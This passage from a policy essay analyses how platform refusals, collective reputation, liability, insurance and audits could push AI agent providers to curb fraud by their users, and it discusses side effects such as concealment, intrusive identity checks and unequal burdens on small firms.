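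Platforms can discourage hiding by punishing it more severely than the original fault. Suppose that at a share of 50 per cent, enforcing platforms refuse all of a provider's sessions once they catch it in disguise. Being caught would then cost $5 million instead of $2.5 million, and a 20 per cent chance of detection would be enough to make fixing the fault cheaper than hiding. A well-known company also risks bad publicity, as Perplexity found when Cloudflare delisted it. An unknown company risks less, but still has to rebuild its record. Gatta and colleagues count lost access and slow recovery among the losses from starting again, and note that a good score is worth less when few interactions support it.

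The example assumes that platforms restore all the lost traffic. If only 80 per cent returns, because some shops never review their decisions, strengthening safeguards is worthwhile only when enforcing platforms receive more than half of the provider's sessions. Under a blanket ban, better safeguards restore no traffic, so the provider can only hide its agents or accept the loss. Most of the bans of autumn 2026 were blanket bans. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) argues for restrictions in proportion to demonstrated harm and against indiscriminate exclusion of agents. Its argument is about fairness, but proportionate restrictions also give providers a reason to improve.

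Customers can add to the pressure by leaving. Suppose enforcing platforms receive 30 per cent of the sessions, and the provider accepts the resulting $1.5 million loss rather than strengthen its safeguards. If one customer in ten then cancels because the agent fails so often, the provider loses another $850,000 from sessions that no platform had refused. Its total loss is now $2.35 million, which makes strengthening the safeguards the less expensive choice. Free-standing agents are probably more exposed to cancellations than agents bundled with a popular chatbot, because people keep the chatbot for other reasons.

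Little direct evidence shows how AI companies respond to refusals. Meta began to sign some of Muse's requests soon after Amazon's block, which is consistent with pressure working. But Meta never gave a reason, and identifying an agent costs far less than policing its users. The experiment that published firms' spam volumes is somewhat encouraging, since Brooks reports that service and technology companies responded most.

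### Why a bad name can outlast bad conduct

A platform that judges a provider treats that provider's users as a group. *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole, 1993) models how such groups behave. In one version, buyers know the average quality of a firm's products but not which worker made the one they bought. Some workers always do good work, some never do, and the rest do whatever pays. The firm sometimes discovers shoddy work and dismisses the worker. Buyers pay more for products from a firm with a good reputation, and its workers share the income, so they have more to lose from dismissal.

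The same firm can therefore settle into either a good or a bad state. Opportunists behave when the firm's good reputation makes their jobs worth keeping. If its reputation is bad, the jobs are worth less, so opportunists cut corners and the firm deserves its bad reputation.

An AI provider resembles the firm, its users resemble the workers, and a ban resembles dismissal. Suppose a user could make $20 from a scam and the provider catches one scammer in four. If most platforms accept the provider's agent, his account may be worth $100 to him, so the scam costs him $25 on average and he doesn't try it. If platforms refuse the agent half the time, the account may be worth only $60, so the scam costs him $15 on average and he profits from it. To deter him, the provider would have to catch one scammer in three instead of one in five. Refusals can therefore weaken the provider's threat to ban people,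 and they will make matters worse unless the provider also improves its detection.

Tirole also found that a group's bad reputation can outlast the people who caused it. In his model of corruption, newcomers inherit the suspicion, gain little from being honest, and become corrupt too. A one-period crackdown has no lasting effect. He presented this as an example rather than a general result, but it is a good reason for platforms not to judge a provider by a single clean month, which the provider could achieve by hiring extra reviewers until the deadline. His remedy for a firm in this state is to dismiss everyone, including the honest employees. The nearest equivalent for an AI provider is to reverify every account, which is expensive but less harsh.

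A later model in Fleckinger (2024) shows that group reputation can also produce higher overall quality than separate reputations, because free-riding within a group can lead its more efficient producers to make more effort. But such groups tend to break up unless some members compensate others. Careful customers of a remote-browser host would have a similar reason to leave if its signature also covered spammers.

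Tirole notes that collective reputation would play no role if everyone could see each member's conduct perfectly. A stable code for each account brings platforms closer to seeing individual conduct, so an honest user's account holds its value.

### Who should bear the cost of misuse

The usual economic view is that whoever can prevent harm most cheaply should be liable for it. *Holding Internet Service Providers Accountable* (Lichtman and Posner, 2004) argues that the law should consider making one party liable for another's wrongs when victims can't reach the wrongdoer, or when the parties can't settle responsibility by contract. The liable party should also be able to detect or deter the harm, or be running a business that unavoidably causes some of it. These conditions are only a starting point. A phone company could detect crank calls by studying everyone's calling patterns, but Lichtman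 and Posner thought the loss of privacy and the interference with ordinary calls would be too great to justify it.

Agent fraud fits the conditions fairly well. A shop rarely finds the fraudster, and it has no contract with the provider, which can close the fraudster's account. Lichtman and Posner also distrusted companies that claim to lack control when they arranged not to have it. A model provider is in a similar position if it sells access to a start-up without asking how the start-up screens its users.

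When the operator and the model provider are different companies, platform refusals may put only weak pressure on the provider. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a provider that sells one model to several competing firms. Accidents caused by the model hurt the firms, and the provider benefits from preventing them only through the fees it negotiates. Competition generally leads the firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits, while the provider may spend too little. For example, if better monitoring by the provider would save operators $1 million in lost traffic, and bargaining gave the provider half of that gain, the provider would reject a monitoring system that cost $700,000. Tsoy considers accidents such as a travel chatbot giving a customer bad legal advice. Agent fraud harms outsiders rather than the operator's customers, so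 the provider may have even less reason to prevent it.

In a paper announced on the blog Technology Liberation Front (2012), Eli Dourado replied to Lichtman and Posner that internet companies already punished one another informally for spreading malicious software, performing some of the functions of a legal system. The McColo disconnection fits that description, but earlier complaints had achieved little, which shows the weakness of informal enforcement.

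### Liability and insurance as alternatives

American lawmakers are divided about whether AI companies should be liable for misuse of their models. In March 2026 the White House recommended that states not hold developers liable for other people's unlawful use of their models (Tran, 2026, *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*). Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have since introduced a bill that would make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Its supporters argue that this would give companies more reason to prevent such attacks. In the House, Lori Trahan has proposed the CLAIM Act, which would help third parties sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The Democrats, who take control of Congress in January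 2027, are preparing further bills on testing and liability.

Lawsuits work well when losses are large and the victim is identifiable. A shop that loses $100 a month to one provider's users will never sue, but it can refuse their orders tomorrow without proving negligence. Unlike refusals, liability doesn't turn away honest customers, and it could reach companies that platforms can't afford to refuse.

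Anderson and colleagues proposed a compromise in which an internet provider would owe a fixed penalty if a machine kept misbehaving for some hours, perhaps three, after someone reported it. They thought ordinary lawsuits would cost too much and that courts would struggle to value the harm from one infected computer. At the time, the best providers removed fake banking sites within an hour, while others took weeks. The proposal was the most controversial of their recommendations when they presented it to the industry. For AI agents, the equivalent would be a fixed penalty for each account still placing orders a day after a shop reported it with evidence.

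Contracts can move liability away from the company best placed to act. The Future of Life Institute (2026) complains that leading developers use contracts to push responsibility onto smaller firms. Its separate model bill for American states would let victims recover damages from any party in the chain behind an AI model, though a developer would not be treated as the manufacturer if someone else had substantially altered the model.

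Insurers could charge AI providers more for weak controls. An essay from the Institute for Law & AI argues that insurers often have better incentives than the people they insure. In its example, a homeowner who makes a house fire-resistant gets nothing for also protecting the neighbours, but a company that insures the whole street gains from every precaution. There are early signs that insurance is strengthening safeguards in AI. Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* reports that some small companies bought cover to win contracts with large customers and had to adopt safeguards to get it.

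Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, doubt that insurance will do much to make AI safer, and their evidence from insurance against hacking is persuasive. Insurers lacked data because victims rarely had to report attacks. They judged clients by long questionnaires that missed technical details, and mostly set premiums by revenue or industry, so a company that improved its security often paid no less. When insurers got involved, they often reduced a client's legal exposure without making an attack less likely. Some insurers are now moving to exclude AI harms altogether, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026).

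Agent fraud may be an exception, because it is frequent and leaves records. If shops pooled their counts of confirmed frauds and total sessions for each provider, insurers could use them to set premiums, much as they do with car accident data. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) makes collecting incident data the first step in its plan for an AI insurance industry. Platforms already hold some of that data and could share it without waiting for a new law.

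### Side effects on providers and their users

A provider under pressure may do things that lower its measured abuse without protecting anyone, or that protect shops at its honest users' expense.

**Fewer published bans** are probably the easiest side effect to produce. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes how fear of liability leads companies to hide the findings of investigations, because the findings could become evidence of negligence. Schwarcz and Wolff report that lawyers hired through insurers sometimes discourage investigators from recording which safeguards were in place. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) warns of a similar problem among AI video companies. Where few developers disclose anything, those that do draw the scrutiny, which discourages the others from disclosing. Platforms can avoid most of this by acting on the abuse they receive and ignoring the abuse that a provider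 announces, but they can't do much about a provider's fear of lawsuits.

Asking every user for a passport is a simple but intrusive way to keep out banned fraudsters, and most of the cost falls on people other than the provider. Suppose that 2 per cent of the example provider's customers leave because they won't upload one, taking 2 million sessions a year with them. The provider loses $200,000. If each session was worth $0.50 to the customer and $0.50 to a shop, as before, they lose another $2 million between them. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) notes that similar proposals for cloud companies to verify their customers have been criticised as conflicting with privacy rules. It describes a less intrusive method, in which software monitors activity and keeps logs only when a precise test indicates misuse. Platforms could encourage this by measuring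 the fraud that gets through and letting the provider choose its controls.

A provider that pays for each fraud has reason to be more cautious than the shop it protects, so it may refuse honest customers. If it earns $0.10 from an honest session and must repay $60 for a fraudulent one, it will want to stop any session with more than about a 0.17% chance of fraud. The shop, which earns $0.50, would accept up to 0.83%. Lichtman and Posner discuss this objection to their own proposal and answer that the remedy is a subsidy, not a lighter penalty. Here, a shop could pay the provider $0.10 for each honest session, which would raise the provider's limit to about 0.33%. A platform could also set an abuse rate below which the provider pays nothing. Anderson and colleagues wanted customers to have a right to quick reconnection because internet providers had removed harmless content after careless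 complaints. A user whose agent refuses to buy a car seat needs something similar, such as an appeal that a person reads.

**Refusals give large providers an advantage.** A provider with 10 million sessions a year in the example earns only $1 million, so it could not justify a $2 million fix even if every platform refused half its sessions. Real costs would shrink somewhat with size, but even a small company needs someone to read complaints at the weekend. Small operators could buy monitoring from their model provider or share a service, and platforms can give them small allowances that don't depend on expensive controls. These measures won't help if large providers are too popular to refuse, because small companies would then pay for safeguards that their bigger competitors could do without.

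Someone whom every provider has banned can still run an open model on his own computer. The equipment and skill this takes will stop many casual cheats, but probably not organised criminals. The gang that allegedly breached 27 organisations was already using open-source agents. Platforms can measure the shift to agents without a provider by watching whether abuse in unsigned sessions rises as abuse from a provider falls. If the rise roughly matches the fall, the provider's controls have only moved the abuse. The banks' experience with spam-advertised shops suggests that a good deal of abuse would move and some would stop.

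### Misuse that platforms never see

Platforms see only the abuse that reaches their own sites, so refusing a provider's agent traffic gives the provider almost no reason to stop a user who asks a model to write malware, draft a blackmail letter or explain how to grow a pathogen, even though some of these are much worse than card fraud.

Some safeguards against shopping fraud also help against other kinds of misuse. A provider that verifies customers and looks for linked accounts will find it easier to remove malware authors as well as card thieves. Other safeguards don't carry over. Training a model to recognise stolen cards, for example, doesn't make it refuse a dangerous biology question. Pressure from platforms could even do harm if it led a provider with ten investigators to move six of them to shopping fraud to avoid losing traffic.

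Providers sometimes strengthen safeguards even when platforms can't reward them for it. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests of refusals on biological misuse, one model's safeguards took far more effort to get past than those of a model released six months earlier. The threat of losing access to shops can't have led to that improvement, but reputation, regulation, staff concern and fear of disaster are all plausible reasons.

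Liability gives AI providers only a partial incentive to strengthen their safeguards. Schwarcz and Wolff point out that if an attacker uses AI to find a software flaw and write code to exploit it, the victim may never learn that AI was involved. Victims can't sue over AI involvement they don't know about, and insurers can't price it. Schwarcz and Wolff therefore favour laws such as California's S.B. 53, which requires large AI companies to report risks and safeguards. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the EU's AI Act mainly requires companies that use high-risk AI systems to follow the supplier's instructions, and doesn't require them to anticipate new malicious uses of agents.

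The remaining option is to have someone inspect the provider. Ramakrishnan (2026) calls liability after the fact inadequate on its own, and in some respects perverse, because society depends on developers to discover the risks. He wants government bodies or neutral experts to check in advance that they are doing so. Of the four precedents, certificate authorities come closest, since they undergo regular outside audits. Those audits missed serious faults at DigiNotar and Symantec, so an inspector of AI providers would need to test the controls by attempting misuse, not just read the company's description of them.
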